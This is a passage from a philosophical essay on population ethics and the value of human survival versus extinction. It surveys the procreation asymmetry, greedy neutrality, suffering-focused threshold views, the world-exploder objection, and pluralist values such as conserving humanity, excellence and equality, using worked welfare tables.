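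Mogensen argues that this does not follow. Holtug's argument assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is a bad thing, which the philosopher Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle. This would be true if "neutral" meant "worth exactly zero", but the asymmetry's defenders cannot mean that. Suppose that Afryea exists at +5 whatever happens, and that we could add Beom-seok at either +5 or +6. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two larger worlds would be equally good. But the world with Beom-seok at +6 must be better, because he is better off in it and Afryea is no worse off.

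"Neutral" therefore has to mean that the world with the extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without them. Many comparisons seem to be like this. A great novel may be neither better nor worse than a great symphony, and this may remain true even if the composer slightly improves the symphony. But the philosopher John Broome showed that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out the goodness or badness of other things.

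| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is better than B, because it has the same people, more total welfare and perfect equality. B is not worse than A, because it only adds a good life. If C were worse than A, then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. So C is not worse than A, even though Afryea has one unit less welfare in C and the only other change, the added life, is supposed to be neutral.

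A third person, Csaba, brings the argument closer to Holtug's case.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 5 | −1 | 5 |

E is not worse than D, because it adds only good lives. F is plausibly better than E, because Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses only two. So F is not worse than D, even though it adds someone whose life is not worth living. If D is extinction and F is a future with some miserable people, the asymmetry does not make extinction better.

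The weakest step is the claim that F is better than E. Someone who gives suffering absolute priority will deny that Csaba's gain can make up for reducing Beom-seok's welfare below zero. But the asymmetry doesn't include this priority, which concerns trade-offs between people who exist in both outcomes.

Even if neutrality is greedy, some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose survival would add one person at +2 and one at −8. It would be better for both to be at −2, because their welfare would be equal and the total higher. But adding two people at −2 is worse than adding nobody, so adding the original pair must be worse too. The asymmetry therefore favours extinction, other things being equal, if future lives would be bad on average.

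Greediness also works against survival.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G | 5 | does not exist |
| H | 6 | 1 |
| I | 5 | 5 |

Outcome I is better than outcome H, because it has the same people, a higher total and perfect equality. But I is not better than outcome G, because it only adds a good life. If H were better than G, outcome I would also be better than G. So H is not better than G, even though Afryea is better off in H and the addition of Beom-seok is neutral.

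Mogensen uses this case to show that other reasons for wanting humanity to survive, such as Frick's idea that humanity is valuable in itself, may not make survival better overall. The argument seems to undermine even the claim that preventing extinction is better because it prevents the deaths of people alive now. Afryea's extra unit could be the years she gains because someone stopped a plague, and Beom-seok could be a descendant who exists only because the plague was stopped. Saving Afryea would then not make the outcome better. This is hard to accept, which suggests that greedy neutrality is flawed as an account of which outcomes are better.

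Broome draws that conclusion. On this account, extra happy lives can cancel almost anything else, whereas the original intuition was that we could ignore them when deciding what to do. He keeps the decomposition principle and rejects neutrality. Others, including Frick in earlier work, reject the principle instead. Frick later proposed that whether one outcome is better than another can depend on which other outcomes are available to choose, so C can be worse than A when they are the only two options. Mogensen replies that A, B and C could happen without being anyone's options, and it is hard to see why C should be worse than A only when someone has a choice.

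### Benatar's argument

Benatar goes further than Holtug and argues that coming into existence always harms a person, however good their life. He applies a version of the asymmetry within each life. For someone who never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad. Compared with never existing, existing therefore has disadvantages but no advantages. Since every life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life.

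Mogensen thinks this argument also relies on the decomposition principle, since Benatar infers that a life is bad overall from its pains being bad and its pleasures only neutral. Suppose Csaba could have either of two lives, each with two periods. In the mild life, his welfare would be +1 in both periods and he would feel no pain. In the mixed life, he would have bliss (+5) in the first period and slight suffering (−1) in the second.

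Benatar accepts that a painless life, like the mild one, is no worse for Csaba than never existing. But the mixed life seems better for him than the mild one, because he gains four units in the first period and loses only two in the second. If so, the mixed life can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to say that it is never good for someone to suffer a little now for greater happiness at another time, as people do when they go to the dentist.

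### What we ought to choose

Even if greedy neutrality means that survival is neither better nor worse than extinction, we still have to choose between them. Thomas asks directly what we ought to choose, and allows that the happiest outcome may be best even when nobody has a duty to bring it about.

On the best-known theory of this kind, we ought to minimise harm. An outcome harms someone who exists in it if they would have been better off under another option, where never existing counts as zero welfare. If we must either create Eve and Cain at +10 each and Abel at −1, or create nobody, then we ought to create nobody, because creating all three harms Abel and creating nobody harms no one. The theory typically implies that we should prefer extinction, since some future people will certainly have bad lives.

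Thomas thinks the theory goes wrong even for a single child. Suppose Eve will almost certainly have a life at +100, with a tiny chance of one at −1. Minimising expected harm would forbid creating her, and so forbid practically all parenthood. It seems much more plausible that creating her is permissible because her life is good in expectation. But if a million couples each have such a child, it may be practically certain that a few of the children will have bad lives. Thomas proves that, under three fairly general principles, if it is permissible to create a child whose prospects are good, it is also permissible to create a group whose lives are good on average. Someone who thinks the certainty of some bad lives makes survival wrong therefore has to explain why ordinary parents may risk creating a bad life.

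Thomas bases his own theories on the idea that some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. Eve's and Cain's happiness cannot oblige anyone to create them, but it can offset the objection that Abel will have a bad life. It is less clear whether their happiness can also offset a loss to people who already exist. For example, if Adam is at +10 and adding two people at +9 would lower him to +9, we ought not to add them on "hard" versions of the asymmetry, but we may on "soft" versions.

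Thomas gives formulas for four versions, which combine narrow or wide with hard or soft. Suppose that survival would bring good future lives worth +100 in total and bad ones worth −10, and that people now alive would either lose or gain 3 units from the effort that secures it. The formulas then give these verdicts on a straight choice between survival and extinction:

| Version | If present people lose 3 | If present people gain 3 |
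| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, soft | Either is permissible | Either is permissible |
| Narrow, hard | Extinction | Survival |
| Wide, soft | Either is permissible | Survival |
| Wide, hard | Extinction | Survival |

The narrow, soft version first adds the effect on present people to the bad future lives, which gives −13 or −7. The good future lives can then raise this total to zero but no higher, so survival is required only if present people gain more than 10. On the other three versions, the good future lives cancel the objection from the bad ones, and the benefit to present people then determines the verdict. Greedy neutrality no longer cancels that benefit, because in these formulas good lives cancel only considerations against survival. If the bad lives came to −200 instead, all four versions would favour extinction in both columns.

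Thomas applies the theories to a harder choice, between leaving things as they are and two efforts that require the same sacrifice from present people. One effort replaces a small chance of extinction with an equal chance of a great future containing 10^20 flourishing lives. The other replaces an equally small chance of a "drab" future with the same great future. The drab future has as many lives, but they are barely worth living on average and some are bad. Person-affecting views can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, so Thomas borrows a rule from voting theory for choices among three or more options.

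All four versions forbid leaving things as they are. The hard versions require improving the drab future, and the soft versions permit either effort. None of them requires removing the risk of extinction, and Thomas says it would be difficult to adjust the case so that any of them did. But in this case, present people only lose from preventing extinction. If it would also save their lives, three of the versions could require it when the only alternative is doing nothing, as the "gain" column of the table shows.

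The drab future matters so much because it contains bad lives, and even a tiny fraction of 10^20 people is far more than the present population. Preventing those lives can therefore justify sacrifices today, even on views with no duty to create anyone. A narrow, hard version of the asymmetry that let good lives offset bad ones more freely would instead require leaving things as they are, though Thomas tentatively rejects it. In a talk on the paper, Thomas concludes that a great many versions of the asymmetry would support efforts to make bad future lives fewer and less bad.

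## Views that give suffering priority

The procreation asymmetry applies to whole lives. If someone suffers terribly for one year and then lives happily for seventy, their life is worth living, so the asymmetry gives no reason against creating them. Many suffering-focused views count the terrible year as a reason against creating them. These views give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, or absolute priority, whether or not the people concerned exist yet.

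### Ways of giving suffering priority

According to negative utilitarianism, one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering in total, and happiness counts for nothing. The idea is usually traced to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, though Mogensen notes that Popper later disowned this reading. Some authors use the name for a theory of which acts are right. Knutsson, for example, defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would lead to less suffering.

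A more moderate view counts happiness but gives suffering extra weight. If a future contains H units of happiness and U units of suffering, its value is H − kU, where k is greater than 1. Survival is good if there are more than k units of happiness for each unit of suffering. On another moderate view, each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. Creating happy people could matter a great deal on Earth, but in a galaxy with trillions of people it would hardly matter compared with preventing misery.

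On threshold views, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) gives an exact version, on which some level of lifetime welfare is so low that adding even one life at that level makes the world worse, no matter how many happy lives come with it and how good they are. Other versions set the threshold by the intensity of an experience, so an hour of torture could cross it in an otherwise good life.

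To see how far these views differ, suppose that survival could lead to either of two futures, both with a trillion people at +50 who never suffer. The first also has a million people in agony at −1,000, while the second instead has ten billion people in mild misery at −10. The people in agony or mild misery never enjoy anything. For now, assume that extinction has a value of zero.

| View | Future with a million people in agony | Future with ten billion people in mild misery |
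| --- | --- | --- |
| Total view | About +50 trillion | About +50 trillion |
| Suffering counts 1,000 times as much | +49 trillion | −50 trillion |
| Negative utilitarianism | −1 billion | −100 billion |
| Threshold at −500, otherwise the total view | Worse than extinction | About +50 trillion |

The future with mild misery contains a hundred times as much suffering as the future with agony. But on the threshold view, only the future with agony is worse than extinction, while on the view that multiplies all suffering by 1,000, only the future with mild misery is. So people who give suffering priority can disagree about which futures are worse than extinction.

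Much also depends on where the threshold lies. Someone could set it so low that nobody could be confident any life will ever fall below it. They could also hold that it takes many tortured lives, say ten billion, to outweigh all possible happiness. But Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people. With that many, the expected number of tortured lives would stay under ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life were below one in 10^18.

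Some suffering-focused views are rules about conduct and do not rank outcomes. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) describes a principle from the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson that forbids trading one person's death or unbearable suffering for benefits to others whose lives are already acceptable. Its implications for preventing extinction are less clear, since the person who prevents it doesn't torture anyone, though they may foresee that some of the people who live as a result will suffer unbearably.

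### The very repugnant conclusion

One argument for going beyond a moderate weighting of suffering starts from a comparison that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the very repugnant conclusion. In a perfect world, ten billion people have a welfare of +100 and nobody suffers. In a mixed world, a hundred billion people only suffer, with a welfare of −100, while 200 trillion others are at +0.1. The perfect world has a total welfare of 1 trillion. The mixed world has −10 trillion from the people who suffer and +20 trillion from the others, so its total is 10 trillion and it is better on the total view.

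Giving suffering more weight doesn't prevent this. If suffering counts ten times as much, the people at −100 contribute −100 trillion. But if the mixed world has ten times as many people at +0.1, they contribute +200 trillion, and it is again better than the perfect world. For any finite weight, adding enough mildly happy people makes the mixed world better. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes work on suffering-focused ethics, suggests that anyone who rejects this conclusion may suspect that happiness cannot outweigh severe suffering.

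Some defenders of suffering-focused views propose a Perfection Dominance Principle. It says that a world in which nobody experiences anything bad and everyone's life has very great value is no worse than a world in which any number of beings experience nothing but terrible suffering, no matter who else exists in the second world. This principle is compatible with Parfit's repugnant conclusion, because the people in his enormous population have drab lives but need not suffer. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion therefore still has to decide whether to accept the principle.

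The mixed world can still be better than the perfect one if enough of other goods, such as knowledge, beauty or justice, can make up for any amount of agony. This is also true if only intense joy can outweigh intense suffering. The extra people in the mixed world could each experience intense joy together with slightly less agony, and enough of them would still outweigh the people who only suffer.

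A stronger version of the principle applies even if those who suffer terribly also have good experiences. This makes sense to people who think it doesn't matter much which experiences belong to which person. But it implies that a world can be bad even if everyone in it is glad to be alive, which makes it much harder to accept than the original principle.

### From modest premises to a threshold

Mogensen shows that a threshold, which may still seem too drastic a remedy, follows from premises that look much less drastic. One main premise, which many people accept, is that ten billion long lives of unrelieved torture are worse than any number of slightly bad lives, ones that are almost but not quite worth living. The other is that no collection of happy lives can make up for an unlimited number of slightly bad ones.

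The argument also assumes that we can always rank two populations as better, worse or equal, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten quadrillion. But we have assumed that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. So one tortured life must be worse than a million slightly bad ones, and the same reasoning applies to any other number.

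Adding any collection of happy lives to the world makes the world worse if we also add enough slightly bad lives. Replacing those slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes it worse still. So no collection of happy lives can make up for even one tortured life.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to support extinction. Dropping the assumption that we can rank every pair of populations helps little, because it still follows that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Letting the ranking depend on people the choice doesn't affect leads to views like the average view, on which animals that died millions of years ago can affect whether we should have children. The total view avoids the threshold because it implies that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones.

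Another way to avoid the very repugnant conclusion is to hold that some lives are good enough to make up for any number of slightly bad ones. For example, we could rank outcomes first by deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and use minor pleasures and pains only to break ties. Mildly pleasant lives then cannot outweigh torture. But enough deeply good lives still can, which the Perfection Dominance Principle rules out.

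Defenders of thresholds sometimes appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a room. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child, rather than because her misery outweighs everyone else's happiness. If she lived in a distant country, and her only connection to the city was that rescuing her would destroy it, Mogensen would no longer find it obvious that we should rescue her.

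Magnus Vinding, in a reply published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, says that the child's misery, though horrific, is far from the worst suffering possible. Destroying a city also adds harms unrelated to whether happiness outweighs suffering. Vinding would rather start with an empty world and ask whether to create both the happy people and the miserable one. This is a better test because nobody has to lose their home or life.

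### Can happiness make up for agony?

Nobody can properly imagine a trillion happy lives, and critics of suffering-focused views say this is why so many happy lives don't seem to make up for a million people in agony. We may also underestimate how good future lives could be, because human suffering has so far probably been more intense than human happiness. But comfortable people can't properly imagine agony either, and evolution may have attached us to life whether or not it is good for us. Because there are biases in both directions, these intuitions are weaker evidence for either side.

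Ignoring scale isn't always a mistake. Most people would refuse to torture someone for an hour to create 10^100 beautiful planets that nobody would ever see, and more planets wouldn't change their minds. This shows that some values may not outweigh agony in any amount. It doesn't show that happiness is one of them, because people experience their own happiness, whereas nobody would see the planets.

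Another objection is that people constantly accept pain for the sake of something good. A swimmer might jump into a cold lake to join her friends. Defenders of suffering-focused views reply that company also relieves loneliness, so she may not be accepting the cold purely for extra happiness. In any case, her willingness to enter cold water is weak evidence that anyone would accept torture. Some people say they would refuse a week of the worst possible torture whatever happiness they got in return.

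In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding questions the common-sense rule that a pleasure is worth some suffering if the person who experiences both thinks so. Some people in extreme suffering judge that no happiness could ever outweigh it. Someone might also agree to be tortured in exchange for pleasure but change their mind during the torture, and it is not obvious which judgement should count. Knutsson and Vinding think we should respect the victim's judgement, and they also give moral weight to the lack of consent from animals and others who cannot judge. Someone's willingness to suffer for their own pleasure doesn't show that benefits to others can justify a person's suffering.

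Threshold views also face a sequence argument. Suppose one person's agony is just severe enough to cross the threshold. It seems worse for a million people to suffer very slightly less intensely, and worse still for a million times as many to suffer slightly less than that. After enough steps, an enormous number of people have only mild headaches. If every step makes things worse, the headaches are worse than the agony. A defender of thresholds must reject at least one step, and so accept that a barely noticeable difference in intensity can matter more than any difference in numbers.

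They answer that similar reasoning about risk leads to a conclusion many people reject. If we start with a guaranteed benefit and repeatedly make it slightly less likely but vastly larger, each change looks like an improvement, but eventually we have traded the guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an astronomical one. Anyone who refuses that trade must also reject a step that looked reasonable. This answer does not work against someone who accepts the trade, as supporters of preventing extinction sometimes do when they rely on a small chance of an enormous future.

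A threshold also creates a problem when there is risk. If even a tiny chance of unbearable suffering outweighs any happiness, a mediocre world without that chance is better than an almost perfect world with it. But the total view, combined with expected value, has a similar problem, because it can favour a world full of agony over a happy one if the world of agony also has a tiny chance of enough bliss.

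A simpler difficulty for pure negative utilitarianism is that it implies an empty world would be better than a paradise containing a single pinprick. Threshold views avoid this because a pinprick is far too mild to reach the threshold. Knutsson instead denies that there is any positive well-being to lose. He says that even his best moments have felt like relief, sometimes mixed with excitement, and never like something above neutral. Knutsson and Vinding compare a life to something that can be flawed or flawless, but never better than flawless. Other people report having positively good experiences, and Knutsson grants that this disagreement may come down to fundamental judgements. Without his claim about well-being, the pinprick case seems to me a strong objection to pure negative utilitarianism.

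### The benevolent world-exploder

The most famous objection to negative utilitarianism comes from Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so Smart argued that using the weapon would reduce suffering and that negative utilitarianism would therefore make it the ruler's duty. He considered using it plainly wicked, and called anyone who did so a "benevolent world-exploder".

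Smart mentions animals in passing, but the argument about the ruler's duty concerns only the human race. This leaves a gap, because other animals would still suffer if every human were killed. There might even be more animals without us. Mogensen suggests that Smart should have spoken of the extinction of every being with welfare.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that even with the gap repaired, the objection does not favour traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be slightly higher. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering. It also implies that killing everyone would be right if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness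 and no better option were available.

Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism does not clearly recommend killing in fewer cases than negative utilitarianism, because there is no clear way to count the cases and negative utilitarianism would forbid some killings that traditional utilitarianism recommends. For example, only traditional utilitarianism could favour killing people and replacing them with beings who would have more happiness but also more suffering. He also thinks that killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is usually easier to defend than killing to create additional happiness.

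Utilitarians of both kinds can say that people get better results by following ordinary rules against killing than by calculating the consequences of each act. Knutsson considers this an inadequate defence of either theory, because both theories still imply that killing everyone would be right if it really had the best results.

Knutsson's argument succeeds against people who reject negative utilitarianism because it can favour killing but accept another theory that can do so too. It does not work against someone who rejects both theories and holds that killing innocent people is wrong whatever the results. Knutsson deliberately focuses on the killing, so his argument also leaves open whether an empty world that came about peacefully could be better than a happy world with a little suffering in it.

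### When survival is the lesser evil

Negative utilitarianism would favour human extinction over any future with suffering if no suffering followed it. But other animals would remain, and another civilisation might cause more suffering than humans would, so even a bad human future can be the better outcome. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, Crisp (2021) treats the value of the planet's continued existence as an open question, given how much suffering there is on Earth.

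Vinding's reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering gives several ways a threshold view could favour survival. Humanity might learn to abolish suffering, or prevent more of it among wild animals than it causes. If all sentient life went extinct, it might evolve again, and there could be hundreds of millions of years of suffering with nobody able to prevent it. Vinding claims only that humanity's net effect on suffering is unclear, not that humanity will probably reduce it.

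On the simplest threshold view, happiness also doesn't affect the verdict when there will be agony with or without humanity. Suppose survival would lead to a million tortured lives and a trillion excellent ones, while extinction would lead to two million tortured lives and no excellent ones. Survival is better on this view because it involves less torture. If the numbers of tortured lives were reversed, extinction would be better, however many excellent lives it prevented. The verdict therefore depends on forecasts of extreme suffering, even if most future people are expected to be happy.

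A threshold view also leaves open how extreme suffering compares with murder, violated rights or people's frustrated wish to go on living. Vinding points out that these could be comparably bad. Someone who thinks they are could then believe that violent extinction would be worse than survival, but that extinction would be better than survival if it happened because everyone chose not to have children.

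### Why proponents oppose hastening extinction

Knutsson and Vinding stress that suffering-focused views can include rights and rules against killing. Even a view on which nothing has positive value can treat destruction as bad in itself. Strict negative utilitarianism has no such rules, so its supporters have to argue against causing extinction by appealing to the consequences of trying.

Most people want humanity to survive, so a movement that tried to cause extinction would come into conflict with them and lose the trust and cooperation it needs to reduce suffering. Knutsson argues that there are strong reasons to compromise with people who have other values, partly because compromise makes each side more likely to achieve what it cares about most. A failed attempt at extinction could also leave survivors more violent and less cooperative, making terrible futures more likely. Anyone unsure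 of their moral view also has reason to avoid an irreversible act that most other views condemn.

Knutsson adds a more speculative reason from decision theory. In a very large universe, many agents may resemble us closely enough that our choices are evidence about theirs. If we decide to override everyone else's values, we should expect more of those agents to do the same, perhaps in ways we would consider terrible. This argument relies on a disputed theory of rational choice, but the case for cooperating with people on Earth doesn't need that theory.

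### What they recommend instead

Proponents of these views generally recommend making bad futures less likely or less severe. Knutsson (2025) concludes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* that people should usually try to prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least don't increase it.

Knutsson bases this on the ethics of imposing risks, without assuming that all happiness is worthless. It may be right to drive slightly less carefully to get an injured person to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians at a little more risk. Doing so merely to make someone's pleasure more intense would be much harder to justify. Knutsson thinks that creating happy people is similar to the second case if it exposes others to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent. But preventing extinction can also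 save people now alive from a painful death, so additional happiness isn't always its only purpose.

Knutsson reviews literature, much of it by the researcher Tobias Baumann, in which the main risk factors include conflict, powerful malevolent people and large-scale space settlement. Knutsson also emphasises the ability to create huge numbers of new beings, because without it the number who can suffer is limited. Proposed remedies include international agreements about space, measures against AI arms races, and AI safety mechanisms designed specifically to prevent vast suffering. Others include extending moral concern to every sentient being and keeping sadistic or psychopathic people out of power.

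Much of this work would also appeal to people who want humanity to flourish. A treaty that prevented an AI arms race could reduce the risks of both extinction and vast suffering. Preventing illness and helping victims of war can also reduce suffering now, and Knutsson thinks that some efforts of this kind create little risk. Vinding argues in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* that even if we cannot predict the long-run effects of such efforts, virtues could still guide us in trying to reduce suffering.

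Under Knutsson's test, some efforts to prevent extinction would look better than others. Helping resolve a conflict between nuclear powers could save lives and make future cruelty less likely. A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive after a catastrophe would do less to make the future kinder, and its supporters would need another reason to think the survivors' descendants would not cause suffering on a much larger scale.

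## Views that value more than welfare

On every view so far, the future's value depends on how well or badly its inhabitants fare. Many people also care whether it contains great art and science, whether it is just, or whether humanity still exists. On pluralist views, such things have value apart from what they add to anyone's welfare.

If welfare and other values can be added together, the value of survival is W + X, where W is the difference survival makes to welfare and X is the difference it makes to everything else. X reinforces the verdict based on welfare alone if it has the same sign as W, and reverses it if it has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. X can also be decisive for people who see no value in creating happy lives, because for them W may include little in favour of survival beyond the welfare of people who already exist.

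In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) classifies views about why extinction is bad. On "equivalence views", which Torres shares, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On "further-loss views", the absence of humanity afterwards is bad too. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held such a view and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The loss Sidgwick had in mind was happiness, but a further loss could also be of something other than welfare.

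### Conserving humanity

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, and that the right response to something valuable includes wanting it to last. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held a similar view about good things in general. He thought we should value them for themselves and not merely for the amount of value they contain, so we have reason to refuse to destroy a fine old painting even if we would get a slightly better one in exchange.

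If a trillion people all lived in one century and humanity then died out, the total welfare could be the same as if a trillion equally happy people lived over a thousand centuries. Most people would still prefer the longer history, which the total view has trouble explaining. Frick's explanation is that we can want humanity to continue without wanting it to be more numerous, just as someone who treasures the Great Sphinx wants it to survive but doesn't want more sphinxes.

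Finneron-Burns objects that humans, unlike sphinxes, die. Humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones, so conserving it does require creating people, though it is unclear how many. A couple who survived a catastrophe but could never rebuild the population would hardly be what Frick wants to conserve. This is a gap in Frick's view, but it leaves the main idea intact, because one can want new people to replace those who die without wanting the population to grow.

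Cohen believed that conservatism was incompatible with always choosing the best outcome. Mogensen disagrees, because a ranking of outcomes can give weight to how long valuable things last. The value of conserving humanity can therefore be part of X. Humanity must end some day, a thought that the critic Adam Kirsch finds hard to refute in a 2023 book on people who accept human extinction, according to The New Atlantis' review *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*. But that is no reason to let humanity end now, just as a painting's eventual loss is no reason to burn it now.

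Frick offers this value to people who accept the procreation asymmetry, though greedy neutrality may cancel it. When W is negative, the total view favours extinction, and Mogensen thinks the value of conserving humanity probably couldn't outweigh W and make survival good. Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, which excludes an unjust institution with some attractive features. If humanity's future would contain so much suffering that the total view favoured extinction, that would be strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole. This seems right if people inflict or ignore the suffering, but less so if it befalls them through no fault of their own.

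Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Mogensen takes this to mean that humanity has forfeited the kind of regard we might have for the Grand Canyon. If so, conservatism gives no reason to favour survival, and whether extinction would be bad depends on welfare and other values.

### Species and ecosystems

A conservative must also care about valuable things other than humanity. Environmental holists hold that species and ecosystems are valuable in themselves, beyond the value of the individual animals and plants in them. Over the past 500 years, species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at rates at least as high as those in the five great mass extinctions, and Mogensen cites an estimate that the losses could reach a similar scale within as little as three centuries. Writers on AI sometimes warn that a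 more intelligent agent could endanger us as we endanger other species, and Mogensen points out that this comparison makes humanity the same kind of threat that they fear.

New species also evolve after mass extinctions. Today's tropical rainforests arose after the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and the biologist Chris Thomas suggests that a new burst of diversity may be starting now. This might console someone who values diversity in general, but not a conservative, who wanted to keep the particular species that are gone.

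In a Literary Hub essay, Todd May writes that while driving through the mountains of North Carolina in autumn, he felt that the ecosystem would be good in itself even with nobody there to appreciate it. In his 2024 book *Should We Go Extinct?*, May weighs happiness and distinctively human experiences, such as appreciating a beautiful painting, against the misery and ecological damage humans cause, according to a Publishers Weekly review. He leaves open whether humanity should go extinct, partly because people could still choose to limit factory farming and deforestation.

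Holism can make X negative, and someone who gave ecosystems enough weight could think human extinction better even if future people would be happy. But the species already lost are gone whether or not humanity survives, so they cancel out of S − E. They count only as evidence about how people will behave, or about whether humanity is worth conserving. Complex life on Earth will probably end in about a billion years as the sun brightens, and only a technological species could carry any of it elsewhere. A holist who expected people to do that might favour survival, though this expectation is optimistic given that people are causing the current loss of species.

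### Achievement

Parfit described people who care less about the sum of happiness than about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be very bad because the highest achievements would come in future centuries. Perfectionism is the view that excellence is valuable in itself. The leading version, by Thomas Hurka, identifies excellence with developing the capacities central to human nature. Excellence is separate from welfare, and someone may give up one for the other, as Achilles did when he chose a short, glorious life over a long, contented one.

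A person can suffer, but it makes no sense to say that someone has developed their reason to a negative degree. If we add up excellence across people, future generations can therefore only increase the total. But achievements can be combined in other ways. Suppose that ten generations have each achieved 8 units of excellence, and that survival would bring ten more generations.

| What follows the first ten generations | Sum | Average | Highest peak |
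| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Ten generations at 5 | 130 | 6.5 | 8 |
| One generation at 20 and nine at 2 | 118 | 5.9 | 20 |

Survival is better in both cases if we judge by the sum, while extinction is better if we judge by the average. Parfit's remark seems to rely on the highest peak, and by that measure survival is better only if later people surpass everyone before them.

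Hurka argues that averaging, or a view that approaches averaging as numbers grow, is a much more plausible way to aggregate excellence than adding. Mogensen illustrates this with Francis Ford Coppola, who made four celebrated films in the 1970s, including *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. His career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had retired in 1980, because his later films contain real achievements by ordinary standards but fall below the level he had set.

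Another of Hurka's principles also gives a reason to expect average excellence to decline. On this principle, the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is the most valuable, and the value of repeating it shrinks towards zero. Unless there is an enormous range of things to achieve, a long-lived humanity will eventually run out of the best ones. If excellence is averaged, that is a reason for humanity to end before the average falls, even if later people would have been comfortable and contented. But extinction would be better overall only for someone willing to give up all of those people's happiness to protect the average.

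Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, is more optimistic about what remains to be done. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one type of stone tool to the next, but people went from discovering cells to editing genes in about 250 years. Knutzen develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction would be a shame because it would leave humanity's long-term endeavours unfinished. On this view, the value lies in progress, such as carrying science as far as it can go, rather than in preserving culture as it is.

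This gives people who see no value in adding happy lives another reason to want humanity to survive, but that reason depends on culture continuing to improve. It may also be temporary, because once science was complete, the value of completing it would no longer be a reason for anyone to exist, and new projects would have to provide one.

Hurka's version of perfectionism is also hard to apply to the far future, when human nature may have changed. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, people have evolved into the Eloi, who are small, feeble and dim. If excellence means fully developing one's own nature, the Eloi may be doing as well as anyone could. There would then be nothing to regret in the change, which is hard to believe.

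### Equality and justice

Many egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. If people keep being born, there will be more such inequalities, so in this respect it would be better if nobody else were born.

The argument depends on how we measure inequality. One simple method is to add up the differences in lifetime welfare between every pair of people. Suppose one population has one person at 10 and one at 20, while a second population has one person at 10 and 999 people at 20. The total difference is 10 in the first population and 999 × 10 = 9,990 in the second. The second therefore counts as far more unequal, although nearly everyone in it is equally well off.

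The Gini coefficient divides the sum of the pairwise differences by the square of the population size and by average welfare. The first population scores 10 / (2² × 15), or about 0.17, and the second scores 9,990 / (1,000² × 19.99), or about 0.0005. On this measure, adding people can reduce inequality, so continued births are not necessarily a reason against survival.

Mogensen assumes that inequality matters between people who live at different times, so progress creates inequality between the past and the future. Suppose 100 billion past people all had a welfare of +1, and survival would add another 100 billion at +9. The Gini coefficient, a ratio measure of inequality, would rise from 0 to 0.4. If survival instead added 9.9 trillion people at +9, it would rise only to about 0.009, because almost everyone who ever lived would then be equally well off. On a ratio measure, a long prosperous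 future therefore adds less inequality than a short one.

Egalitarians can also keep the simple sum and count equality as a positive good. Arrhenius notes that the population of 1,000 has 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones, which could make it better overall. Parfit instead denied that adding a worse-off person with a life worth living makes an outcome worse in terms of equality. Mogensen still finds both assumptions of the argument against survival credible: that inequalities add up and that equal pairs contribute nothing good.

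Even so, egalitarians generally accept that enough welfare can outweigh inequality. On their view, inequality usually makes a good future somewhat less good without making it bad overall. It could make the future bad overall if W were only slightly positive.

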